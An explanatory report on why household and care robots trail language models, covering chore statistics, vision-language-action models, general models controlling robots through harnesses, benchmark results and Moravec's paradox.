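# Robots for housework and care: why they trail language models, and when they might arrive

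## What does a household or care robot have to do?

A household robot does physical chores in a home, such as cleaning floors, folding laundry or putting dishes away. A care robot helps people with daily tasks they cannot manage alone, such as washing, dressing or getting out of bed. Simple household robots, such as robot vacuums and lawn mowers, are common. In its *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025), the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted about 20.1 million consumer robots sold worldwide in 2024, 97% of them for domestic tasks. It counted 536 robots for care at home.

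Robots that can do one chore after another in an ordinary home, as a hired housekeeper does, remain rare. Engineers have tried to build them for decades, and the success of language models has made their rarity more noticeable. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models and can explain in detail how to make a bed. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* likens them to people who have read every book on sailing but never left dry land.

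### The work to be done

Americans aged 15 and over spent just under two hours a day on household activities in 2025. Women averaged 2.38 hours and men 1.58, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities*. The table lists the physical chores that took the most time, converted to minutes.

| Activity | Average per person per day | Share of people doing it on a given day | Time spent by those who did it |
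|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing food and drink | 34 min | 62% | 55 min |
| Cleaning indoors | 20 min | 23% | 83 min |
| Lawn and garden | 11 min | 10% | 114 min |
| Laundry | 10 min | 16% | 63 min |
| Clearing up the kitchen | 9 min | 25% | 35 min |
| All household activities | 119 min | 81% | 148 min |

Cooking, cleaning, laundry and kitchen clean-up together take about 73 of the 119 minutes. Pets, repairs, paperwork and the garden account for most of the rest. These numbers come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), which interviewed about 6,100 people by telephone about the previous day. Interviewers recorded only the main activity at any moment, so someone who folded shirts in front of the television may have counted as watching television. A federal shutdown also left a gap in the autumn data. The people most likely to need help with housework also do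 a lot of it. In the survey, people aged 65 and over did 2.7 hours of household activities a day, compared with 43 minutes for those aged 15 to 19.

Health workers divide care needs into two groups. Activities of daily living are basic self-care tasks: eating, bathing, dressing, using the toilet, and moving between bed and chair. "Instrumental" activities are the tasks of running a home, such as shopping, cooking, cleaning and managing medicines. A housework robot could take over many of the instrumental activities without touching anybody, but helping with the basic ones means handling a human body.

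Estimates of how many people need such help vary with the definition. In 27 OECD countries in 2022, 19% of people aged 65 and over reported some limitation in basic or instrumental activities and a further 3% reported severe ones, according to the OECD's *Self-rated health and disability at age 65 and over*. A 2025 meta-analysis of 133,827 older adults worldwide, cited in *Influencing factors and network analysis of latent profiles of care demands*, found that 26% had a disability in basic activities and 45% in instrumental ones. The McMaster Optimal Aging Portal's *Long-term care* puts the number of older people worldwide who cannot meet their basic needs independently at 142 million. That total is uncertain, since WHO's *Providing access to long-term care for older people* states that global data on the need for care do not exist. Europe has firmer figures, and WHO/Europe's *Partnering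 with the EU to strengthen long-term care systems* projects that the number of people with care needs in the European Union will grow from about 31 million in 2019 to 38 million in 2050.

The OECD's *Access to long-term care* reports that 70% of people who received long-term care in 2023 received it at home. In 22 European countries, 47% of older people who lived at home with at least one limitation said they lacked either sufficient help from family and friends or any formal support. On an average day in 2025, only 1.5% of Americans gave physical care to an adult in their own household, but those who did spent about 70 minutes on it.

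### Moving, handling and finishing a chore

Locomotion is moving the robot's own body, for example by rolling, walking or climbing stairs. Manipulation is grasping, moving and changing objects with hands or grippers. Locomotion is much more advanced than manipulation. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, found that robots were already delivering food in several cities and carrying goods through warehouses, while most tasks that involve handling objects remained in the laboratory. Rivière and Denain attribute the difference to tolerance for error, since a robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Crossing a room also involves no contact forces, and skills learned for it in simulation carry over better to the real world.

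Moving around while handling objects is harder than doing either alone, because lifting something changes the robot's balance and stepping forward changes what it can reach.

A whole chore requires even more, because the robot has to complete every step in order. Rivière and Denain define taking out the trash as removing the bag from its indoor bin, closing it, carrying it outside and dropping it into the outdoor bin. By February 2026, Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus had picked up a bag and dropped it into an outdoor bin, and a wheeled robot from Loki Robotics had carried one out of a building by elevator. Neither had taken a bag out of its bin or tied it shut.

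The robot's body limits which chores it can attempt. A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, with two arms and usually two legs. According to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), the main reason for this shape is that people have built the physical world around their own bodies. The review also lists drawbacks, including high cost, short battery life, safety risks, and competition from simpler machines that do many single jobs better. Sales are still small, at about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, according to an International Federation of Robotics press release published by LiveNews.co.nz as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). A wheeled robot is more stable but can't climb stairs. *Meet Memo, a home robot that can grab wine glasses* (Min, 2025) describes one such robot, Memo, from the Californian start-up Sunday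 Robotics, clearing a dinner table.

Engineers compare bodies by their degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways a hand, arm or body can move. A plate in the air has six, three for its position and three for its orientation. An arm therefore needs at least six to set a plate down anywhere within reach at any angle. The human arm has seven degrees of freedom, so the elbow can swing clear of a cupboard door while the hand stays still. A simple two-fingered gripper adds one more, opening and closing, while a human hand has more than twenty.

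### Unloading a dishwasher

A person unloads a dishwasher in a few minutes while thinking about something else. A robot must first stop where its arms can reach the back of the lower rack. Then it has to grip the door handle and move its hand along the arc the door follows as it swings down, because a straight pull would strain the hinge or break its grip.

Then it has to see the clear glass, reflective steel and overlapping white plates in the rack, under whatever light the kitchen has. Software must work out from the camera images where one plate ends and the next begins, and how each piece is tilted. The robot's own hand blocks the view when it grasps a piece. The American robot company Figure put extra cameras in its humanoid's palms for this reason (*Introducing Helix 02*).

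The robot must then decide which piece to take out first so that nothing else falls, whether that piece is clean, and where it belongs in this particular kitchen. General AI models suit this part of the chore, and Rivière and Denain expect them to be used increasingly to work out where things go and how much of a job is done.

To unload a dishwasher, a robot has to choose where to grip each object. It can reach little more than the rim of a plate in a rack, with another plate close on either side, and it has to pick each fork out from among others. Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* lists similar difficulties in loading: separating stacked plates, passing a glass from one hand to the other to turn it over, and fitting dishes into racks that allow an error of about a centimetre.

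A robot also has to control force, which a camera cannot measure. It has to grip a wet plate firmly enough to keep it from slipping, but hold a thin glass gently enough not to crack it. When the plate touches the stack in the cupboard, the robot has to detect the contact and stop pushing. Figure's fingertip sensors detect a force of about three grams, enough to register a paperclip.

Finally, the robot has to check the result. It should make sure the cup is standing before it lets go and the rack is empty before it closes the door, and it should try again if a piece slips.

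Figure counted 61 separate actions when its humanoid unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes. The robot closed a drawer with its hip when its hands were full. Sunday Robotics counted 68 interactions with 21 objects when its robot, Memo, cleared a table and loaded the dishwasher.

### How a robot learns a chore, and how to score it

A robot's policy is the program that turns what it senses into its next movement. For household chores, the policy is now usually a neural network. Developers often build it on a pretrained language model that also takes in images, and the result is called a vision-language-action model. Much of its training data consists of demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a task being done. Developers often collect these by teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, for instance with a virtual-reality headset, while the robot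 records camera images and joint movements. A person can also use teleoperation to do the chore itself, so a film of a robot folding towels may show the skill of a hidden operator. It therefore matters whether the company states that the robot worked autonomously.

Robots are usually scored by their success rate, the share of attempts in which they complete the whole task without human help. If each of Figure's 61 actions succeeded 99% of the time, and any failure ruined the chore, the robot would finish about 54% of its attempts (0.99⁶¹ ≈ 0.54). At 99.9% per action, it would finish about 94%. Real robots do somewhat better than this calculation suggests because they can recover from some mistakes, but a high success rate on single grasps is still a poor guide to how often a robot will finish a chore.

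### Why single-purpose machines succeeded

A dishwasher avoids nearly all of these difficulties. A person does the seeing, gripping and placing while loading the rack. The machine only has to spray hot water and detergent at everything inside a sealed box, whether or not it is dirty. If a pan comes out greasy, it can go through again.

The robot vacuum's task is narrow in another way, because it works on a flat floor and never has to pick anything up. Its mistakes also do little harm. It bumps a chair leg and turns, or misses a patch that it will cover the next day. Stanford University classes the early models as robots that used no AI. Rivière and Denain put the market for cleaning robots and robot mowers at $10 billion.

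Companies do the same in industry when they arrange a workplace around a robot. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks thousands of different goods in a zone that people do not enter. Few families would rebuild a kitchen for a robot, and Rivière and Denain point out that nobody wants to retrain a robot after buying new pans. Single-purpose machines have left people the work in between, such as loading, unloading, wiping, sorting, and picking socks off the floor before the vacuum starts. Nearly all of this work consists of manipulating objects in a place that changes daily.

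### Four milestones

Claims about household robots often sound alike but refer to very different milestones: a laboratory demonstration, success in homes the robot has not seen before, unattended daily use in a home, and hands-on care of a frail person. A robot can be at different milestones for different chores, so a result or forecast means little unless it specifies the chore and the milestone.

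In a laboratory demonstration, the robot completes the task autonomously in a place its developers control, often the one where they trained it. Figure's dishwasher film is an example. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* observed that the company gave no error rate or number of attempts, so the film shows that the robot can do the chore but not how often it succeeds.

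Success in unseen homes means the robot completes the whole chore, at a stated success rate, in homes that supplied none of its training data. The handles, cupboards, crockery and lighting are new to it. Rivière and Denain call this ability "transfer", regard it as the main bottleneck, and advise readers to assume a robot lacks it unless the developer has demonstrated it.

In unattended daily use, the robot does the chore for months with no engineer in the room, no remote operator and no family member watching. Speed matters little, because a robot that works while the family is out can be several times slower than a person and still save them time. Rare errors matter much more. The Toyota Research Institute's *TRI Taking on the Hard Problems in Manipulation* (2019) asked what a family would think of a robot that broke one dish a week, or threw away a child's hand-painted mug because it did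 not recognise it as a mug. For a household that unloads thirty pieces a day, breaking one a week means handling 99.5% of pieces without breaking them.

Hands-on care of a frail person means physically helping with the activities of daily living, such as lifting them out of bed, washing them and steadying them on the way to the toilet. The robot must now handle a person who is heavy, soft and easily hurt, who moves on their own, sometimes without warning, and who can be frightened or refuse help. If the robot makes a mistake, a second try may come too late, because a fall can break a hip.

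## How does a language model come to move a robot's hands?

A language model outputs text, while a robot's motors need a stream of numbers. Engineers connect the model to the motors in one of two ways. They can train the model on robot demonstrations, which turns it into a vision-language-action model (VLA). Or they can use direct control, leaving a general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra unchanged and giving it software tools for steering a robot. VLAs date from 2023 and run most of the robots that have come out of the investment boom since then. Direct control drew wide attention only in September 2026.

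### RT-2 and its eight numbers

*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the current generation of robot models to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. A few months earlier, Google had built PaLM-E, a language model that also took in images. PaLM-E could output an English command such as "move the blue block to the left", and a smaller model on the robot turned it into motion. The RT-2 team removed the smaller model and trained PaLM-E to output the motion directly.

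RT-2 worked in a loop. The robot took a picture with its camera and sent it to a Google data centre, because the model was too large to run on the robot. RT-2 received the picture with a written question about what the robot should do next to carry out its instruction. It returned a string of eight numbers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". The robot decoded the string, moved its arm a few inches and took a new picture to start the next round. One instruction could take dozens of rounds.

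| Part of the string | What it sets |
|---|---|
| 1 | Whether to carry on or end the task |
| 128, 91, 241 | Position of the gripper: left-right, forward-back, up-down |
| 5, 101, 127 | Rotation of the gripper: roll, yaw, pitch |
| 217 | How far the gripper opens or closes |

Google divided each range of movement into 256 steps, so 128 is about the middle of a range. This encoding let the team keep the language model's design, because the model could predict numbers the same way it predicts words. Training needed only examples that paired an image and an instruction with the right string of numbers.

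The best-known test of RT-2 used a can of Coca-Cola and framed photos of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift. When researchers entered "move coke can to Taylor Swift", the robot picked up the can and moved it towards the right photo. Karol Hausman, then a member of the team, recalled that the robot data contained nothing about Swift, so the link between her name and her face had to come from the web. The grasp and the movement came from demonstrations that people had recorded by teleoperation in Google's test kitchens. Web pretraining let the robot apply its movements to a wider range of objects and instructions, but it taught the robot no new movements.

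RT-2 was also slow, since every few inches of movement required a round trip to a data centre. Each prompt contained only the newest image, with no record of earlier steps and no touch data. Expressing movements as a string of numbers was a further limit, because a language model writes one number after another. That works for a single arm with a simple gripper, but Figure's *Helix*, which introduces the company's own VLA, describes a humanoid upper body that needs 35 values 200 times a second. RT-2 would have had to write 7,000 numbers a second to control it.

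### Smooth movement and split brains

Hausman and four other roboticists left Google and co-founded Physical Intelligence, the company behind the π models. In π0, the first of them, a separate action module reads the language model's internal representation of the scene and the instruction. The module then outputs a short stretch of continuous movement, known as an action chunk, all at once, so the movement doesn't have to be decoded from strings or rounded to one of 256 steps.

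The action module produces the chunk by flow matching. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel*, set out the mathematics for a wheeled humanoid that they built at Carnegie Mellon University with a module of the same kind. Their chunk contains 29 numbers for every moment it covers: nine for the position and orientation of each hand and of the head, and one for each gripper. In training, the software takes a recorded chunk A and an equally large block of random noise ε, and mixes them in a proportion s between 0 and 1:

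X = (1 − s) · ε + s · A

The network receives the mixture X, the value of s, the camera images and the instruction. It has to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded movement. Suppose a demonstration has the gripper at 0.3 and the noise is 0.9. Halfway between them the mixture is 0.6, and the network should predict 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6.

When the robot is working, it has no recorded movement to aim for. The software starts with fresh noise, then repeatedly uses the network to compute a direction and takes a small step that way until it reaches a complete movement. Starting from noise helps avoid averaging different demonstrations. If half the demonstrators reached around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that learned the average would drive the hand into the cup. With flow matching, one draw of noise leads to the path on the left and another to the path on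 the right.

The robot also has to keep moving while the computer works out the next chunk. Tao and colleagues give the network the movements the robot will make in the meantime, so the new chunk continues from there without a jerk.

Physical Intelligence has since extended this approach. It designed π0.5 to work in places outside its training data. According to Tao and colleagues, the April 2026 model π0.7 can follow strategy notes and visual subgoals as well as instructions. Visual subgoals are images of how the scene should look partway through a task.

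Figure addressed speed by splitting the model in two. In Helix, introduced in 2025, a language model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) processes the camera images and the instruction seven to nine times a second. This part, called System 2, condenses what matters for the task into a single list of numbers. System 1, a network about ninety times smaller, uses that list and fresh images to set targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. It makes about 25 adjustments for each update from System 2, so it can correct a grasp without waiting for the next one. Both networks run on the robot. During training, Figure's engineers put a small time gap between the two networks' inputs to match the real delay, so the fast network learned to work from slightly old guidance.

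Helix 02 added a third layer in 2026, which Figure calls System 0. This small network handles balance and contact, sending commands to the motors 1,000 times a second. Figure states that it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. System 1 now also controls the legs and takes input from the palm cameras and fingertip sensors. In the dishwasher run, System 2 turned an instruction such as "Walk to the dishwasher and open it" into a goal, System 1 turned the goal into joint positions, and System 0 kept the robot upright while it moved. These descriptions are the company's own. In September, Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced Helix 2.5, which is meant for work in homes the robot has not seen before.

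A newer family of models, called world action models, joins a policy to a world model, which predicts what the robot will see next. A VLA outputs only a movement, while a world action model also predicts the camera images that should follow from it. This approach is attractive because ordinary video shows how cloth folds and water pours, even though it contains no motor commands, and a network that has to predict such images must learn some of this. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 and the humanoid model Being-M0.7 are both world action models. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge in *HITCH* that VLAs and world action models both produce fluent movement, but that they usually need many demonstrations of each task and can perform worse when there are few.

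### Direct control by a general model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, with demonstrations of three-dimensional modelling that made roboticists curious. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that the following week Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and had it copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams found the fifth version astonishingly good.

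Nobody had trained Astra as a robot policy. It controls robots through a harness, software that passes camera images to the model, lists the commands it may use, carries them out and reports what happened. The model's performance depends a lot on which commands the harness offers. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, had already tested several language models on a range of robot bodies in July, with commands that ran from individual motors up to more abstract instructions. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a study of Astra on 12 benchmarks and eight real robot set-ups, found that it did worse when setting joint angles than when specifying where the hand should go. A harness can also let the model program the robot. In NVIDIA's *Auto Discover /skills for Robots*, a general model writes a control program, examines the record of a failed run,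 repairs the program and saves the working version as a skill to reuse.

Four projects from 2026 show how much of the movement the general model can handle. They are, from finest control to coarsest, KnowBody, HITCH, HomeBody and Pixel.

In KnowBody, the model chooses positions for the hand itself. Lou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) observed in *Know Your Body* that a model may understand a task but have no information on how a particular robot's movements produce an effect. They used GPT-6 with a single robot arm, a two-fingered gripper and three cameras. When the robot writes with a pen, for example, the tip must touch the paper, but the robot accepts commands only for its hand. If the tip should be at point x and sits at an offset r from the hand, the hand has to go to x − r, with r turned to match the hand's orientation. KnowBody stores such relations for the model to look up. The first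 ones come from hardware measurements and a single recording of the arm putting bread in a basket.

Lou and colleagues ran 32 trials, half with KnowBody and half with the standard harness of OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent. KnowBody completed 12 of 16 and the standard harness 4 of 16. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 1% of the time. But with four trials per task, the figures for individual tasks are rough. The table also gives results for the released version of π0.5 on the same arm, without extra training for these tasks.

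| Task | Standard harness | KnowBody | Model decisions per KnowBody success | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy duck in a box | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 15 | 19 of 20 |
| Push an apple onto white paper | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 21 | 2 of 20 |
| Write a digit with a marker | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 45 | 0 of 20 |
| Pour water from bottle to bottle | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 67 | 0 of 20 |

A trial failed if the arm dropped the object or the model reached its limit on decisions. When Lou and colleagues let the system keep what it had learned, it needed 29 to 53% fewer decisions for its fifth success on a task than for its first. *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a simpler task, pressing an elevator button. In 30 simulated trials, a full description of the robot's shape and cameras cut the average time by 57%, and in 12 trials on a physical robot, such information cut it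 by about half.

HITCH has the model control a whole humanoid, the Unitree G1, a Chinese robot with legs. The model picks a point in the camera image, and the harness returns its position in space, measured with a depth camera. The model can then set the height of the pelvis, the lean of the torso, the path of each hand and a place to walk to, and a learned controller turns these settings into balanced motion. HITCH is a hybrid because Lu and colleagues did train their model, the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B, to use these tools. They used simulated examples from programs that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote, and no real camera images.

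On a real G1, the model carried a box from one table to another in 13 of 20 attempts and walked around obstacles to a stool in 6 of 10. A successful carry took about a minute. The model's decisions took a fifth of that time and the robot's motion took nearly half. The G1 had rubber hands that could only press a box between their palms, which limited the test to two tasks. Lu and colleagues point out that each command finishes before the model sees a new image, so the robot cannot react mid-movement.

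In *HomeBody*, the general model controls the motors less directly. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), from Caltech and Stanford University, asked whether a robot still needs a VLA between the reasoning model and its basic skills. They gave Astra control of a G1 in a kitchen the robot had not seen before. The robot first walked around collecting video, depth images and laser scans, which Astra used to build a simulated copy of the room. The copy serves as a memory of where things are when they are out of view. Astra then carried out requests by calling skills from a library, which included navigating, picking, placing, opening a drawer and picking something out of a drawer. These skills retry automatically when a movement misses.

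One person asked the robot to gather the coffee bags and throw away the milk and juice cartons that had gone bad. Another had forgotten their medicine and asked for it, and the robot found it in a drawer it remembered, handed it over and threw out a carton. Two filmed tasks are too few to establish a success rate. The tasks were also slow. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026) pointed out in *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* that the film was heavily sped up, and Huh and colleagues label their clip of the robot reaching into a drawer as running at 4 to 14 times real speed.

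Pixel combines a general model with learned movement. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash receives the request and a camera image and draws up a plan from a fixed list of skills. The user approves the plan before the robot starts. Each skill has a short instruction and a description of success. A flow-matching policy of the kind described above then moves the robot. Gemini compares images from the start, middle and latest moments of each skill to check whether it is finished. If progress stalls repeatedly, the robot stops and asks the user for help.

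The learned policies averaged 82.0% on three tasks demonstrated with wearable grippers, such as putting toys in a basket, and 78.7% on three taught by teleoperation, such as hanging up a jacket. These figures measure how far the robot got through each task, so they are higher than success rates would be, and they do not test Gemini's planning. The robot also moves slowly because Tao and colleagues slowed the recorded human movements to half speed so that it could follow them accurately. Pixel can only decline requests outside its skill list.

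### What general intelligence supplies and what it does not

General models are now good at understanding a request and planning the steps. HomeBody worked out which drawer to open from a sentence that did not mention a drawer. Companies expect to use general models in this role, and Epoch AI reports that Elon Musk has described the chatbot Grok as the future coordinator for Tesla's Optimus robots.

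Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (late November 2026) tested language models on controlling a simulated G1 in ten kinds of task. Each model had five practice runs per task, then attempted ten new scenes with the notes and code it had written. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor delivered. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. But across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

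*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports mixed results on how well Astra notices failure. The model often recognised that an action had failed and tried something else. Its success on RoboDojo, a demanding set of two-handed tasks, roughly tripled when it could take ten times the usual number of steps. But it often struggled to tell whether a task was physically complete, or which condition remained unmet. It could also lose track of side effects, such as a refrigerator it had left open.

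Other projects ran into the same weakness. Lou and colleagues used a second model call to check each important outcome, without showing it the first call's report of success. In HITCH, written reasoning sometimes hurt performance. After training on the benchmark's own tasks, the model succeeded in 98.9% of simulated episodes without written reasoning and 89.4% with it. Most of the extra failures began when the model selected a point on the table behind an object and then calculated carefully from the wrong distance.

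Contact and force are harder still, because a general model works from camera images, which don't measure force. On real robots, Astra was good at picking objects up from a table but had trouble with soft objects and precise contact. When the robot company Galbot tested Astra in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the model struggled to coordinate several fingers touching an object in the hand.

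HITCH shows how much a robot's success can depend on the controller that moves its body, even when its decisions are correct. Lu and colleagues ran the same task programs in simulation with different controllers. The programs succeeded 97.9% of the time with the team's own controller, but only 27.9% and 12.9% of the time with two other published controllers. Those two fell short on sideways and backward steps, so the robot stopped too far from the table to reach anything.

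Speed is the widest gap. Galbot had Astra control 30 seconds of simulated walking, which took 250 calls to the model at an average of 40 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours in total. The simulation had to pause during every call. A real robot that is losing its balance cannot pause, so the humanoid projects leave balance to a fast controller, as Helix 02 does.

Even when balance is taken care of, slow decisions are a bigger problem in a home than on a benchmark. Astra's gains from extra steps came in simulation, where a failed grasp does no lasting harm. On physical robots, safety and mechanical limits and the passing of time allow fewer repeated attempts. If someone moves a cup during the computation, the model's next command will be based on the cup's old position.

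Combining the two kinds of model makes up for some of what each lacks, probably because they are good at different things. In the KnowBody table, π0.5 was nearly perfect at the simple pick-and-place task and useless at writing, while GPT-6 had some success at every task. Galbot paired Astra with π0.5, so that Astra corrected the target and brought the hand into position before the faster policy took over. The pair succeeded in 48% of attempts on a selection of RoboDojo tasks. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* went further and had Astra review and adjust each movement π0.5 proposed before the robot made it. This worked much better than Astra alone, but the constant checking was expensive. Reviewing longer stretches of movement at a time gave a better balance of cost and success, but the robot then moves for longer before Astra checks again.

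## Why is physical skill expected to come after intellectual skill?

General AI models plan chores much better than they carry them out. Roboticists ran into the same imbalance in the 1960s. It is called Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who described it in the 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but much harder, perhaps impossible, to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around.

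This observation, now called Moravec's paradox, is the usual reason for expecting robots to trail language models. People also use the name for several other arguments, which differ on whether the gap will last.

### What Moravec saw

*Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984) describes the early evidence. By about 1965, programs could play games and prove theorems in narrow fields nearly as well as people. Researchers then connected a camera and a mechanical arm above a table to computers more powerful than those that had handled chess and calculus, but these systems could find a block and grab it only "sometimes, with luck". A good camera picture consisted of a million numbers, and nothing in them marked where a block began. The Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot that ran until 1980, computed for about 15 minutes before each metre it moved. It took five hours and a full battery to cross a large room.

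Moravec's explanation was that our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection devoted large, efficiently organised parts of the brain to these skills. People do not notice how hard the skills are because everyone has them and uses them without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Moravec called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed that people are not very good at it. On this account, it is easier to build a program that matches people at chess than a robot that matches them at picking up a block.

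In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to match one human retina, and about ten trillion to match a whole brain. He also estimated that the average computer of the time was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

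These figures show that the original claim was about computing power. The forum essay *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* distinguishes it from the looser version common today, in which whatever is hard for people is easy for computers, and vice versa. Computing power has since caught up. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to have enough computing power in the 2020s, and a single graphics chip for video games now exceeds ten trillion operations a second. Robots still struggle with plates, so either the estimate was much too low or computing power was only part of the problem.

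### The order in November 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

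Later that month, Artificial Analysis published its test of language models controlling a simulated humanoid. The models loaded almost nothing into a dishwasher. Robots with policies trained for housework did better, but still had middling success at ordinary chores in homes they had not seen.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) had made a similar point eleven months earlier, that language models could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level but could not write down the answer with a pencil. That has begun to change. In the KnowBody trials, GPT-6 usually managed to write a digit, though slowly.

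### Text already existed

Language models could be trained on writing that people had produced for other purposes, including the web and a substantial fraction of all books ever written (Newman, 2026, *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*). Nobody had a comparable store of robot data. Companies have to pay people to do manual tasks while cameras and gloves record them, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks explains in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*.

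Text also suits intellectual work better than chores, because a written proof is the finished product, while a written recipe leaves out how hard to press the knife. Video shows more, but Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the university's news site that it doesn't reveal the detailed motions people make. Scientific American cites an estimate by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the largest language models had in training. So experience is plentiful, but robots lack recordings that connect what the eyes see with what the hands do.

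A shortage of data cannot explain why intellectual skill was already ahead in the 1960s, when programs proved theorems without learning from any collection of text. But if a shortage of data is holding robots back now, they should improve quickly wherever someone supplies demonstrations, and there is good evidence that they do. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson posted 15 challenges for humanoids, such as opening a door with a round knob or buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Holson expected them to take years. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, or ten by the count of the newsletter Understanding AI (2026).

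The company taught its robot by teleoperation, using 176 successful demonstrations, or about eight hours of data, to teach it to turn a sock inside out. The robot succeeded in 52% of its attempts across the challenges, and on almost all the challenges it took four to ten times as long as a person. A few hours of demonstrations were enough to teach the robot a new skill, but not to make it reliable. In January 2026 Holson posted harder challenges, including making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no solution to any of them.

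Brooks doubts that more recordings of the current kind, such as videos of people at work, will be enough. At least 18 families of neurons contribute to human touch, and he writes that nobody is collecting rich touch data or recording how people respond to the forces they feel. Figure's newer hands measure force at the fingertips, but that is only a small part of what skin detects.

### Checking an answer and trying again

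Programs in the 1960s had no text to learn from, but they had exact rules. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, uses such rules to explain why AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming. The program AlphaZero became superhuman at Go by playing millions of games against itself, each with a clear winner. Similarly, Lean, a program that checks proofs, lets a model write a proof, find out at once whether it is valid and try again. A wrong attempt uses some computing time but makes no physical mess.

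Household robots cannot practise this way on physical objects. Figure's humanoid took four minutes to unload and reload a dishwasher. At that speed, one robot working around the clock would finish 360 runs a day and need more than seven and a half years for a million. Someone would also have to reset the kitchen and clean up broken glasses. A thousand robots would need about three days, so spending more money could save much of the time, but it would not prevent the breakages.

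The attempts are also difficult to score. Lean can definitively check a proof, but GPT-6 Astra often had difficulty determining whether a physical task was complete.

Lee's argument also applies to office work, where the obstacle isn't physical. Lawyers, architects and salespeople deal with other people, and nobody knows how to simulate people well enough for a model to practise with the simulations. AI has changed these professions much less than it has changed programming.

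### Why running came before washing up

A robot can learn a task in simulation if the simulation is accurate enough. Roboticists call the loss of performance when a policy moves from simulation to a physical robot the sim-to-real gap. Lee reports that Figure gathered years' worth of simulated walking in a few hours, and that the resulting policy worked on a real robot without adjustment. Brian Machado, chief executive of Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that the gap is small for walking because "the floor doesn't do anything." It stays in place and keeps its shape whatever the robot does.

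To teach hammering, a simulation has to reproduce the forces and friction between the hammer and the fingers as the hammer shifts in the hand. A small inaccuracy can produce a swing that works only in the simulation. In a 2017 experiment that Lee describes, a simulated hand that learned purely by trial and error gripped the hammer awkwardly, while a policy that also learned from human demonstrations held it better. Many household objects, such as a pillow, a bag of chips or a glass of water, are harder to simulate than a hammer because they change shape as well as position, and each responds differently when someone picks it up.

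The results follow this division. In August 2026 a Chinese humanoid, Tiangong Ultra, ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. It won the final the next day in 8.64 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026). Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58 seconds. A year earlier the winning robot took 21.5 seconds, according to Asséo's *The jagged frontier gets a body* (2026).

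The champion robot could not stop, however, and crashed into a padded barrier beyond the finish line. Asséo, who has a commercial interest in robots, attributes this to uneven progress in software, with balance control far ahead of the layer that turns perception into action, which still handles unexpected situations badly. Moving around outside a racetrack is also harder than the sprint suggests. Fortune (2025) reported from a conference that many humanoids still struggled with stairs.

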